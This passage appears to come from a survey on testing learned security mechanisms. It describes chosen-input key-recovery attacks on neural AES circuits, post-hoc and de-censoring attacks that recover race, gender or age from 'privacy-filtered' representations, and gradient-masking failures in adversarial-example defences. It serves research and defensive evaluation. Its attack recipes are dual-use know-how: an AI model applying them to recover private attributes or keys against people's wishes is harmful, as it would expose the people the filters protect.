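The attacker sees only the final ciphertext, not these results. The attacker encrypts a message twice, changing one bit to 0.1 the first time and −0.1 the second. If the corresponding key bit is 0, the rest of the network receives the same numbers both times, so the ciphertexts are identical. If it is 1, they usually differ. The attacker can find each key bit separately, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the key instead of doubling with every extra bit. In the sample output published with the code for *Deep Neural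 Cryptography* (2026), the attack recovers all 128 bits of an AES key from 512 pairs of inputs. Kim (2026) describes a similar attack in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*.

Shamir gives a simpler example of how much real inputs can help. Suppose a network outputs 1 for one secret string of $n$ bits and 0 for every other string. With only bits as inputs, an attacker has to guess strings until one works, which may take $2^n$ tries. For the secret string 101, the network can compute

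$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1).$$

An attacker who can submit real numbers sets every input to 0.5 and raises a different one by 3 in each query. Raising the first or third input gives 2.5, and raising the second gives 0, so three queries reveal the string. In general, the attack takes $n$ queries.

An obvious defence is to clip every input to the range from 0 to 1. This rules out −0.1, but the attacker can still recover the key by using AES's substitution tables, called S-boxes. After the XOR, AES passes the bits through these tables, each of which turns 8 bits into 8 others. In the natural network version, slightly changing an S-box's input changes its output unless all eight output bits are 0, and the only input that gives eight zeros is 01010010. The attacker tries different values for a message byte until small changes to it stop affecting the ciphertext. That byte XORed with the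 key byte must then be 01010010, so the attacker can work out the key byte. Trying all 256 values for each of the 16 bytes takes 4,096 pairs, the same number as in the published output.

This matters less if the network receives messages from an ordinary program, which can reject anything that isn't a 0 or a 1. Such filtering is harder if the cipher is inside a larger network whose earlier layers produce real numbers, which is the sort of use Gerault and colleagues have in mind.

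An attacker hardly needs unexpected inputs against current learned ciphers, because ordinary messages break them as soon as Alice reuses a key. But if training ever produced a cipher that withstood chosen messages under a reused key, unexpected inputs would be an important further test, because Alice accepts any real number while training covers only the two values that stand for bits. Shamir says the attack also works, with some changes, on networks that use sigmoid functions, as the 2016 networks do.

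### A proof and the arithmetic underneath it

Gerault and colleagues also developed a repair and proved that it works. It first rounds the inputs with a steep step function,

$$\text{STEP}(x) = 3\big(\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - \text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23)\big),$$

which gives 0 for anything below one third and 1 for anything above two thirds. Inputs between the two are still a problem, because a ReLU network cannot jump straight from 0 to 1. The repair therefore adds a mask that forces the whole output to zero whenever any input falls in that gap.

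The proof shows that an attacker learns no more about the key from real-valued inputs than from bits. If any input is in the gap, the output is always zero. Otherwise the network encrypts a definite string of bits, and any further effect on the output depends only on numbers the attacker chose. An attacker could therefore work out every response from ordinary encryptions of bits, so the network is as secure as AES. In the published benchmarks, the repair slows encryption by only 2.8 per cent for a single block and 0.3 per cent for 10,000 blocks.

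In September 2026, Kim and Lee recovered the AES-128 key from the repaired network with 128 chosen queries (*Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*). The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them, so the attack does not reveal a mistake in the proof.

Their attack uses an input that the repair fails to turn into a bit. Rounding in STEP can cause this. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers around three million are 0.25 apart, so for $x = 3{,}000{,}000$ the two subtractions in STEP round to 2,999,999.75 and 2,999,999.25. Their difference is 0.5 instead of one third, so STEP gives 1.5 instead of 1. The mask does not help, because three million is far from the gap. XORing this 1.5 with a key bit gives 1.5 if the key bit is 0 and 0.5 if it is 1, neither of which could occur with real bits.

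Kim and Lee found suitable inputs in all four number formats they tried, including 64-bit, so more precise arithmetic doesn't solve the problem. They also extended the attack on the unrepaired network to AES-256, whose key is twice as long as AES-128's. The earlier attack recovers the half of the key used in the first step, and their extension recovers the other half with about $2^{39}$ queries.

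They block their own attack on the repaired network by clamping every input to the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step. This does not change the cipher, and the original proof still holds for exact real numbers. Nobody has yet proved that the whole network is secure in the arithmetic that computers use.

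## Test privacy filters with an attacker trained afterwards

The method used to train learned ciphers has a more practical use in filtering sensitive information out of data. A company may want software to assess job applications without considering the applicant's race, or a phone may send a cloud service enough of a photograph to classify the scene but not to identify the people in it. Deleting the sensitive label isn't enough, because the rest of the data often reveals it. One remedy is to train a network to filter out the sensitive attribute while a co-trained adversary tries to recover it.

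These filters have no key. The legitimate recipient and the attacker see the same output, so the filter has to destroy the private information instead of encrypting it.

### How adversarial removal works

The usual system has three networks. An encoder $h$ turns an input $x$, such as a tweet, into a list of numbers called a representation. A task classifier $c$ uses the representation to predict something useful, $y$, such as whether the tweet is happy or sad. An adversary $a$ uses it to predict the protected attribute, $z$. With $L$ as the loss, the adversary minimizes $L(a(h(x)), z)$, while the encoder and the task classifier minimize

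$$L\big(c(h(x)),\,y\big) - \lambda\, L\big(a(h(x)),\,z\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the attribute matters compared with doing the task.

Programmers usually implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ during backpropagation. This pushes the encoder away from changes that would help the adversary, and lets all three networks train at once. The adversary gets no extra training steps, whereas the 2016 Eve got two for each of Alice's.

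The formula also uses the plain subtraction that Abadi and Andersen avoided, so it rewards the encoder for making the adversary wrong instead of unsure.

### The 2018 result

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this method on tweets. The two main tasks were to predict a tweet's sentiment, labelled using the emojis they had removed from it, and whether it had mentioned another user. The protected attributes were race, gender and age, each with two categories. An earlier project had estimated the race labels from location and wording, so they really separate African-American English from Standard American English. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time on every label.

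They first trained an encoder for sentiment with no adversary. Race was uncorrelated with sentiment in the balanced data, yet a network could recover it from the encoder's representation 64.5 per cent of the time.

Adversarial training appeared to work. The adversary's accuracy on race fell to around 50 per cent and stayed there, and was 49.0 per cent after 50 rounds. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a post-hoc attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets. This attacker reached 56.0 per cent, and 59.7 per cent on 166,000 tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training.

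The other settings gave similar results. Post-hoc attackers recovered race 63.1 per cent of the time when the main task was predicting mentions, gender 58.5 per cent and age 57.3 per cent. On 10,000 test tweets, random guessing would rarely score more than a percentage point away from 50 per cent.

The size of the gap between adversary and attacker is less clear. For race and sentiment, the results table lists a gap of 5.0 points, but the attacker's accuracy of 56.0 per cent is 7.0 points above the adversary's 49.0. The 5.0 would be correct if the table compares distances from chance, since flipping the answers of an adversary that is right 49 per cent of the time makes it right 51 per cent of the time. Elazar and Goldberg don't explain the figure, so quoting the two accuracies is safer. For race and mentions, the table's gap of 9.2 points implies that the adversary was still about four points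 from chance, so it had not been completely beaten.

The gap may exist because the encoder and adversary had removed the private information from the training tweets by memorizing them. To check, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90 per cent of those tweets and tested them on the other 10 per cent. The attackers still scored between 58.1 and 64.3 per cent, so the information was present even in the data the adversary had trained on. The attackers' main advantage was that they trained against an encoder that was no longer changing.

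Many people write more than one tweet, so an attacker with 56 per cent accuracy on single tweets could do better by combining its guesses about the same author. If its mistakes on different tweets were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets would get the author's race right about 89 per cent of the time, or about 98 per cent if its accuracy on single tweets were 59.7 per cent. The real figures would probably be lower, because one person's tweets resemble each other and the attacker would tend to repeat its mistakes.

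The attackers also do much better on some tweets than they do on average. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment with ten random starts and found 946 tweets, almost a tenth of the test set, on which at least nine of the ten attackers agreed. The attackers were right about 776 of them, or 82 per cent. Some of these tweets contained obvious clues such as dialect spellings.

### Stronger adversaries in training

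Elazar and Goldberg then tried to improve the filter by strengthening the adversary. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, changed the weight $\lambda$, and trained against several adversaries at once. The table shows how often an attacker trained afterwards recovered each attribute under the best setting they found for each method. The main task was predicting sentiment in the race experiments and predicting mentions in the gender and age experiments.

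| Training adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One, standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| One, larger | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| One, different weight | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Several | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

The last three rows make the methods look better than they are, because each figure is the best of several attempts. No single setting worked well everywhere. The best larger adversary had 8,000 units for gender but 500 for age, and no larger adversary improved on the standard one for race. At $\lambda = 5$, the sentiment classifier did no better than chance. Five adversaries gave the best result for race, but with ten the main task failed to train. Resetting the adversary's weights from time to time didn't work any better.

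Training against a larger adversary could even make the filter worse. When Elazar and Goldberg used data in which race and sentiment were correlated, an attacker recovered race 60.6 per cent of the time if the filter had been trained against the standard adversary, and between 63.8 and 69.4 per cent of the time if it had been trained against a larger one. A tester therefore can't assume that a filter is better because it beat a larger adversary.

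### Does the leak carry over to new people?

The gender and age data came from only 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. If the same person's tweets appear in both the training and test data, an attacker can learn that person's habits and seem to have learned about gender. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, investigated this problem in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019).

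Barrett and colleagues retrained the mention filters and tested the attackers on writers who were not in the training data. The attackers recovered gender 53.7 per cent of the time and age 53.5 per cent. On tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts from other collections, scores were between 48 and 53 per cent, except for age on blogs, which was 55.1 per cent. They concluded that the attackers had relied on patterns specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions about new people.

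They were right that the original test could not establish a leak for new people. Anyone testing a filter should keep each author's data entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. But their results don't show that the filter worked either, because attackers trained on unfiltered representations also scored only 50 to 52 per cent on the other collections.

Their attackers also never trained on the new collections. A real attacker could gather labelled tweets from its target population and train on those. That an attacker trained on 436 other people failed is only weak evidence that a real one would.

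Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, which had the most worrying results. The tweets used for race came from a collection with 2.8 million users, so the attacker probably had little chance to learn individual users' habits. It also did better on unseen tweets than on the original test set. But the unseen tweets came from the same collection, so we can't tell from them whether the leak extends to other kinds of text.

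The dispute matters less for judging the adversary. The adversary and the post-hoc attacker had the same tweets, so the adversary could have used any pattern the attacker found, even one specific to those 436 people. Barrett and colleagues call their results "orthogonal" to the main 2018 finding that adversarial training does not always remove the attribute.

### A better attack on the same filter

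Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found similar failures with other kinds of data. They gave the post-hoc attacker the same architecture as the training adversary. On medical records, it identified which of nine age bands a patient belonged to 32.0 per cent of the time, compared with 32.5 per cent without the filter and 16.0 per cent by guessing. On tweets, it identified which of 151 people was the author 34.3 per cent of the time, compared with 38.5 per cent without the filter. These attackers did much better than those in an earlier study of such filters, which used logistic regression, a simpler method than the adversary the filters had trained against.

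Increasing the weight on hiding the attribute often hurt performance on the main task without hiding it much better. The increase made the attacker more accurate at predicting race from face photographs and authorship from Yelp reviews.

Song and Shmatikov then designed an attack they call de-censoring. The attacker needs some labelled inputs of its own and the ability to run them through the filter. It first trains a network to predict the sensitive attribute from the unfiltered inputs. It then trains a second network to turn each filtered representation into the internal features that the first network computed for the same input. Finally, it predicts the attribute from these reconstructed features.

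For face photographs, always guessing the most common race is right 42.5 per cent of the time. An attacker with unfiltered representations was right 62.2 per cent of the time, and the filter appeared to reduce this to 53.3 per cent. De-censoring raised it to 59.4 per cent, undoing more than two thirds of the apparent protection. Since processing cannot add information, the first attacker must have missed information that was still in the filtered representations. Retraining an attacker of the original design would have exposed some of the leak, but the filter would still have looked much better than it was.

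Training against an adversary also can't protect attributes that are missing from the training data. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then had an attacker infer race from the classifiers' representations of faces of four races. The attacker was right about 61 to 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as when the training photographs had included all four.

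### A proof for linear attackers

It is possible to prove that a filter works against linear attackers, which make predictions by multiplying each number in the representation by a weight and adding up the results. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any loss that is convex in the prediction, if and only if the average representation is the same for every group. Such losses include squared error and the cross-entropy used in most classifiers.

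One direction of the proof is short. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. With a linear predictor, the group's average prediction is also the prediction for its average representation. If $X$ is the representation and $z$ the group, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b + w\cdot X,\, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(b + w\cdot \mathbb{E}[X \mid z],\, z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(b + w\cdot \mathbb{E}[X],\, z)\big].$$

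The last step holds because all groups have the same average. The right-hand side is the loss from making the same guess for everyone, so the weights $w$ do not help the attacker.

LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the data. It rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, this removes at most one direction. It requires no adversarial training. In a test on short biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

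A linear attacker can still succeed despite this guarantee. Suppose the representation is a single number. It is −1 for three quarters of group A, 3 for the rest of group A, and 0 for everyone in group B. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. But if the groups are equally large, an attacker who guesses "A" for every number below −0.5 is right 87.5 per cent of the time. That rule is a linear classifier, but training with a convex loss would not find it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can rank members of one group above members of the other even when the groups' averages are equal.

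A non-linear attacker can do even better by checking whether the number is zero, which gives the right answer every time. LEACE would also leave the parity cipher from earlier unchanged, because the average ciphertext is the same for both values of the message bit. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that stopping every non-linear attacker while keeping the rest of the data is intractable unless we know in detail how the data arose, because in the worst case the attribute could be encoded cryptographically.

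The proof also applies to the groups' true averages, which in practice a user has to estimate from a sample. If the filter later processes a different population, the averages may differ again.

Even so, this is much stronger evidence than beating a co-trained adversary. It covers every set of weights a linear attacker could have, including those that gradient descent would never find, and it defines exactly how the attacker is scored.

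### Protection against one kernel

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues tried to extend linear removal to non-linear attackers. They used kernels, formulas for the similarity of two inputs. A kernel lets a linear method work with combinations of the original numbers, such as squares and products, without listing every combination. In their game, one side removed a direction from this larger set of features while a linear adversary tried to predict the attribute from what remained. They then trained a network to convert the result back to the original kind of representation.

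They applied this to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and tried to remove information about whether each word was associated with men or women. Before filtering, attackers using any of the kernels were right more than 99 per cent of the time. After filtering, attackers using the same kernel with the same settings were right 49 to 75 per cent of the time on average, depending on the kernel.

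The protection did not carry over to other attackers. Against a filter built with a polynomial kernel, an attacker with identical settings got 59 per cent, but an attacker using a polynomial kernel with different settings got 98 per cent. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97 per cent against all seven types of filter, so the filters had removed almost none of the information it used.

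One type of attacker, which used a sigmoid kernel, scored only 49 per cent against every filter. A tester who happened to choose that attacker would have passed all seven filters.

### Recent methods

Newer filters try to make the representation statistically independent of the attribute, which would defeat every attacker. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train an encoder to minimize a measure of dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. In practice, they can only estimate this measure from a sample.

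The paper introducing Obliviator tests the result with several kinds of non-linear attacker and reports the highest accuracy any of them reaches. In its main comparisons, which included tweets from the race collection used in 2018, attackers could still predict the attribute with accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier methods were applied. Obliviator brought that accuracy close to chance, but sometimes considerably reduced performance on the main task.

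In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduce this loss of accuracy by training an encoder to make the representation independent of the attribute, and a decoder to rebuild the original input from the representation and the attribute together. On biographies represented by the language model BERT, their filter kept accuracy at predicting professions at about 74 per cent when accuracy at predicting gender was near chance, compared with 56 to 61 per cent for Obliviator at the same level of leakage.

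Simai and colleagues also prove that if the independence and the rebuilding are both perfect, the representation reveals nothing about the attribute and keeps everything else. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of the other information in the input, which is often false for something like gender and profession. They also say that training on a finite sample may not reach the perfect case. The proof therefore doesn't certify any particular trained filter, and they too rely on attackers trained afterwards to measure how much information about the attribute remains.

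*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) reports the lowest leakage in a broad comparison. Its method repeatedly trains a neural network to detect the attribute, then edits each representation to weaken the signal the network detected while keeping the representation similar to natural ones. Every eight rounds, it trains a new network from scratch, because removing the easiest signal can expose another. The method was tested on 39 combinations of a language model and an attribute. After LEACE, a newly trained neural network still did about 18 points better than chance. After the strongest version of the *MANCE* method, it did 1.6 points better than chance on the 33 combinations where the edits lowered accuracy on a control task by no more than one point. When the limit on lost accuracy was three points, average leakage was 0.0 on 37 combinations.

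These results are very good, but they probably look slightly better than they should. For each combination, Avitan and colleagues measured leakage on the test data after every step and reported the step closest to chance. Each test set had 2,400 examples, so the accuracy of a network that was only guessing would typically vary by about one percentage point. Choosing the best step therefore partly selects for luck.

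The attacker in the final test was also the same general kind of network that the method had trained against. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are measurements under a fixed test procedure and do not guarantee that the attribute is unrecoverable. Protection transferred badly between kernels in 2022, so the next test should use other kinds of attack, including de-censoring.

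## Attack classifiers and game players in ways they were not trained on

Many of the privacy filters failed against attackers that worked differently from the ones in training. Image classifiers have a longer record of the same problem, because researchers have spent years breaking each other's defences. It affects even Go programs that play far better than any human.

### The attacker inside adversarial training

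An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Researchers often test models against adversarial examples using CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. In the usual test, the attacker may change each value by up to 8, which a person would hardly notice.

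The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on images that an attack procedure has altered to fool it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $L$ the loss and $S$ the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to limit the damage. Like Alice and Bob's ideal loss, this scores the defender against the best possible attacker. If the value were close to zero, almost no image would have an allowed change that fools the model.

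Nobody can compute the most harmful change exactly for a large network, so training again relies on an approximation. Unlike Eve, this one is a procedure with no weights of its own, which follows the classifier's gradients to find a harmful change. It starts afresh on every image, so it never lags behind the defender as Eve does. But because it depends on the classifier's gradients, the classifier can defeat it by producing misleading ones.

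The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every colour value by the full amount allowed, $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction increases the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

If the loss rose in a straight line, this would be the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, works better when the loss curves. It takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips any value that has moved too far. It can also start from a random point near the image and repeat the search from others.

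For example, suppose that moving a distance $d$ in the direction FGSM picks raises the loss by $d(8-d)$, for $d$ between 0 and 8. The loss peaks at $d = 4$ and returns to its original level at $d = 8$. FGSM moves the full distance of 8 and leaves the loss unchanged, while PGD with steps of 2 stops at 4, where the loss is highest.

PGD takes a lot of compute because each step needs another pass through the network. Training with single-step attacks takes much less, so researchers kept trying it.

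### Beating only the training attack

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several versions of the attack, then tested each one with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points. The limit on changes was 8 throughout.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
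| One step of 8 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven smaller steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues named the failure in the first and fourth rows catastrophic overfitting. In both versions of the attack, almost every change is exactly 8 up or down. In the fourth row, this happens because a step of 16 from anywhere in the allowed range overshoots the edge, and clipping brings it back. The classifier learns to cope with changes of 8 but remains vulnerable to smaller ones. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a collapsed model, the harmful changes it found tended to lie between zero and the limit, as in the example above.

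The collapsed model still does very well against the attack it trained on. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured one such model's accuracy at 76.62 per cent under FGSM, the training attack, and 0.00 per cent under ten-step PGD. An earlier version, saved before the collapse, scored only 34.31 per cent under FGSM but 26.01 per cent under PGD. A comparison using only the training attack would therefore have favoured the collapsed model.

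Zhao and colleagues argue that the collapsed model infers the correct label from the attack's change to the image. FGSM uses the correct label to compute that change, so the change can contain a pattern typical of the class, which the model can learn to recognize instead of the object in the picture. This would explain why such models sometimes classify attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones.

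The collapse is also sudden. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent within a single pass through the training data. More frequent saves of the weights showed that the drop took about 75 batches, during which accuracy on unaltered images rose. Pan then moved the weights gradually from a robust average of recent versions to the collapsed version. The model lost about 70 per cent or more of its robustness while the training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its usual level, so someone watching the loss would have had almost no warning.

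A slightly stronger attack isn't necessarily a good test either. Pan measured 86 per cent accuracy under three-step PGD on a model that ten-step PGD was defeating. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows the same collapse with a one-step method other than FGSM.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) had already explained why training allows this. A model can get a low loss against a single-step attack either by becoming robust or by curving its loss surface near each image so that the gradient points the wrong way. Training favors neither solution, because both give a low loss. The second is an example of gradient masking, in which damaging changes still exist but are hard to find using gradients.

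Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a classifier for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, that other researchers had trained against a single-step attack. The classifier misclassified 22.0 per cent of unaltered images and 26.6 per cent of images altered by the training attack, so the attack seemed to have little effect. Tramèr and colleagues then added a small random step before the same attack, to get away from the distorted area around each image. The error rose to 64.8 per cent. An undefended classifier of the same design misclassified 80.0 per cent of images under this modified attack, so most of the apparent protection was gone.

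They found another telling sign when they altered images to fool other networks and then showed them to this one. The most successful of these attacks caused an error rate of 40.8 per cent. An attacker who can see the model's weights could use the same images, so if their attack does worse than one made without the weights, it is broken.

To stop the model from weakening its own attacker, Tramèr and colleagues trained new classifiers partly on images altered to fool other, fixed networks. This helped against the type of attack it imitated. When the altered images came from four networks, including the one being trained, the worst error on images made to fool other networks fell from 40.8 to 33.4 per cent. But the random-step attack still worked about as well as before when it could use the new model's own gradients.

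One of these classifiers served as a baseline in a 2017 competition between attackers and defenders, and most of the final entries built on it. The winning defence averaged 95.3 per cent accuracy over all the submitted attacks, but some attacks cut its accuracy to as little as 11.8 per cent. The competition scored defences on their average accuracy, which hid these failures.

### Defences broken after publication

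A few steps of PGD are usually enough to detect catastrophic overfitting. Many published defences passed tests like this but failed later, when someone designed an attack specifically for that defence.

The best-known survey is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). It examined nine defences, all from one leading conference, that were claimed without proof to resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for a kind of gradient masking. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

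*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes how this can happen. Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding every colour value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding step were not there, then try the resulting change on the real system. Other defences add randomness, which the attacker can reduce by averaging the gradient over many runs. Others pass the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient explodes or shrinks to almost zero.

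After 2018, researchers began to check new defences for typical symptoms of obfuscated gradients, such as adversarial images made for another model working better than a direct attack. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass the usual five checks and still have obfuscated gradients. The checks are based on the cases known when the list was written.

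Researchers also began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks before publishing, which is much better practice but did not solve the problem. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although the inventors had all tried to evaluate their defences with adaptive attacks. The inventors' attacks were incomplete, and no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

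The nine defences of 2018 came from one conference and met a stated description, so seven failures out of nine gives a rough idea of how often such claims were wrong at the time. The thirteen defences illustrate a range of strategies. Their failures show that surviving an inventor's honest attempt to break a defence is weak evidence of security, as Schneier said of ciphers, but not that every defence fails.

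The 2020 paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one needs careful tuning. Language models that write their own attack programs, like those that broke published ciphers, may make automation possible.

### A defence that mostly held

Adversarial training with PGD is the important exception. Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 that their CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered images and 45.8 per cent of images under their strongest attack. In 2020, after many other defences had been broken, Wong and colleagues wrote that the method was still empirically robust.

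It also won its training game, so something else must distinguish it from the defences that failed. One difference is that Mądry and colleagues checked whether their approximate attacker was close to the best they could find. For several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the losses were all similar, with no rare case of much higher loss. PGD was therefore unlikely to be failing through bad luck or too little effort.

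The results under different attacks also formed a sensible pattern. Accuracy was 56.1 per cent under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under the seven-step PGD used in training and 45.8 per cent with twenty steps. Giving the attacker more computation lowered the defender's accuracy by a few points, whereas the collapsed models lost all of theirs. Images altered to fool a separately trained copy were less effective than a direct attack, leaving accuracy at 64.2 per cent, as one would expect if the gradients were informative.

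Mądry and colleagues also made a modest and precise claim. They specified which changes the attacker could make and admitted that their model failed on more than half of the attacked images. They published their code and invited others to do better.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" went further than its evidence when it described projected gradient descent (PGD) as a "universal" adversary among methods that use gradients. It compared this class of attackers to the cryptographer's class of all attackers with limited computing time. The cryptographer's class is far larger because it includes methods that don't use gradients, such as the Gaussian elimination that breaks the parity cipher. Even among gradient methods, the claim that no attack would do much better than PGD was a conjecture based on experiments, though it has held up fairly well.

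Training may not require a strong attacker. Wong and colleagues trained a model against an attack that takes a single step from a random point, and it reached 46.06 per cent accuracy under attack. That result has also held up. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, lists a model from their work at 43.21 per cent, according to *Auto-ART* (2026). Wong and colleagues conclude that a defender can train against a rough approximation of the best attack, provided the test afterwards uses a strong one. The evidence for robustness comes from the attack used in the test, whichever attack the model trained against.

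RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Two are improved versions of PGD, and another, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masking gradients does not stop it. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the ranking for the usual limit of 8, published between 2018 and 2024. The model ranked fifth in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) scores 70.69 per cent, so the best score is somewhat higher. Among methods that use low-compute single-step training, Pan reports the highest score at 50.45 per cent, and 27.15 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

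This is real progress since 2017, but an attacker still succeeds on almost three photographs in ten, including the few that the model gets wrong without an attack. The scores are also upper limits, because a standard set of attacks is not adaptive, and an attack designed for one of these models might lower its score further.

All of these figures apply only when the attacker keeps to the allowed changes. Mądry and colleagues also trained a classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it kept 89.3 per cent accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2017 that rotating the digits by 20 degrees before the attack lowered accuracy to 65 per cent, while rotation alone caused errors on less than 5 per cent of the digits. When they also flipped five random pixels in each image, accuracy fell below 50 per cent, although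 people could still read them easily.

They also showed that the MNIST result was less impressive than it looked. Most pixels in these images are completely black or white, and a change of 0.3 cannot push such a pixel past the halfway point. Rounding every pixel to black or white therefore undoes most of the attack. An ordinary classifier with this rounding step and no adversarial training had an error rate of at most 11.4 per cent under a multi-step attack. No such shortcut exists for colour photographs, so success on MNIST was a poor guide to success elsewhere.

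### What a proof adds

Certified robustness means proving that no allowed change to a given image is harmful, rather than searching for a harmful one. The proof covers even the changes that no known attack would find. It is the same kind of statement as the cryptographer's claim about every attacker, but it applies only to one set of changes.

For small networks, verification software can sometimes determine exactly whether any allowed change to an input would fool the network. Once we know which ReLU units output 0, the rest of the network is a linear formula, and finding the worst change is easy. The software searches through the possible combinations of zero and nonzero units, ruling out large groups at once.

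Wong and colleagues did this for two small MNIST classifiers, with changes of up to 0.1:

| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.66% | 96.7% |
| Single step from a random point | 97.53% | 96.8% |

The true figure lies between these two numbers, so PGD missed harmful changes on at most about one image in a hundred. The model trained against the much weaker attacker was just as robust. This is excellent evidence, and more attacks could not have provided it.

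The proof can take too much computation to complete. In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with each additional unit, and larger changes leave more units undecided. Wong and colleagues could not complete the proof for the same small networks with changes of up to 0.3, or for any network trained on larger images.

Faster methods give up some accuracy. One tracks only the range of values each unit could take. Suppose an input $x$ can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit outputs $x$, another outputs $1 - x$, and a third adds them. The sum is always 1, but because the first two outputs each range from 0.4 to 0.6, the method calculates a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for the sum. After many layers, such errors can make a robust network impossible to certify. Training a network to be easy to certify helps, but Wong and colleagues noted in 2020 that the guarantees were still weaker than the robustness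 adversarially trained models showed under attack.

A certificate also applies only to the changes it covers. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which targets certified defences. It makes a change too large for the certificate to cover but smooth enough to look natural, such as a faint shadow or tint. The system then misclassifies the image and can issue a certificate for the wrong answer. The proof is still correct, because it shows only that small changes to the altered image would not change the classification.

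### Go programs that trained against themselves

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The strongest programs learn by self-play, which means they train against a copy of themselves that improves as they do. One might expect this to remove weaknesses, since an exploitable player would lose to its copy and learn from the loss. In idealized versions of self-play, the players converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

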